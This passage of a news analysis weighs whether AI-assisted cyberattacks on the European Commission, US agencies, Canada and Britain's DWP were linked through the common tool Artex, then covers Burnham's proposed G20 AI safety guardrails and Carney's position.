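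Reports link Artex to the Commission and the American intelligence system, but nobody has publicly linked it to NEXCOL or the DWP. Even if investigators found it in all four, the attackers could be unrelated, because Artex is so common. If two unrelated attackers each picked a tool at random, with each tool's chance proportional to the number of servers the Cyber Centre found running it, they would pick the same one about 31% of the time. This figure is rough because one attacker may run many servers.

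A trace specific to one operator would help link the breaches. Suppose the ministry that runs the beekeepers' permit site and a fisheries office in the next province both find files typical of Artex on their servers. Two different people may have downloaded the same program. If both offices also find that the intruder connected from the same private server on the same night, a single operator becomes much more likely. No government has published such a match between any of these breaches.

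Shaun Williams, a senior director at the security company SentinelOne, told Martin that he was more concerned about the wide availability of tools like Artex than about its use in the Commission breach. He said such tools let attackers exploit flaws faster, more cheaply and with less skill. If he is right, we should expect several unrelated attackers to hit governments in the same season.

The targets do not settle the question. A foreign intelligence service would want NEXCOL's export files, might want the American system, and could use a list of people who take courses on EU policy. The DWP took its own services down, so the outage that stopped British pensioners from updating their claims shows little about what the attackers were after, even if a foreign service had less obvious reason to want it.

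China is suspected in the American case, but that does not implicate it in the others, because North Korean and criminal groups also use Artex.

The official wording is also similar. Canada's Chief Information Officer wrote of "AI-enabled tools", and McFadden of an attack "enabled by AI tools". But the two countries' cyber agencies work closely together in the Five Eyes alliance and would probably describe unrelated attacks in much the same words.

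US officials did not at first describe the incidents at the Treasury, the CIA, the ODNI and the FBI as a single campaign, and Ancell (2026) reported on 25 November, in *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach*, that they cited no wider attack. The Commission disclosed two earlier breaches in 2026, one in January involving Ivanti software and one in March in its cloud systems. Officials have not linked either to the October attack on the Commission.

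Canada's disclosure did not link its breach to any of the others. The Chief Information Officer mentioned "similar incidents" around the world, but named no other government and did not suggest the same people were responsible. CircleID's *Canada Confirms Government Systems Breached in Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack*, published on 2 December, covered the Canadian, British and Commission breaches together and noted that nobody had established a link between them.

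### Burnham's G20 plan and Carney's position

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and on 30 November Burnham said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, built around four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, who Burnham told MPs might work inside the AI companies, should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

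The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's help to other countries testing advanced models.

The plan mostly addresses Burnham's chief worry, that AI systems could soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He read MPs a letter in which the institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. His office mentioned the DWP attack when discussing domestic security.

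The last of the four guardrails applies most directly to breaches like these, but it would be hard to enforce. Attackers already have copies of Artex and mostly run it with Chinese models, so an agreement that bound only American and British developers would leave them with the same tools. Because China belongs to the G20, the group is a more useful place to negotiate than an alliance of Western countries, though agreement there would probably be harder to reach.

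Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning Burnham, asked whether the AI companies would cooperate. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were worried and thought governments needed to intervene.

Burnham ordered an investigation into the DWP attack and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government is also promoting a bill that would require operators of essential services, such as energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It has promised only to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services, so the DWP might not have to meet that deadline.

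Carney also wants to pursue AI safety measures through the G20, among other groups. This fits Burnham's plan but does not commit Canada to the four guardrails, and Carney still has his own proposal for a "technology stability" board. The six months he called essential end in early June 2027, during Britain's G20 presidency.
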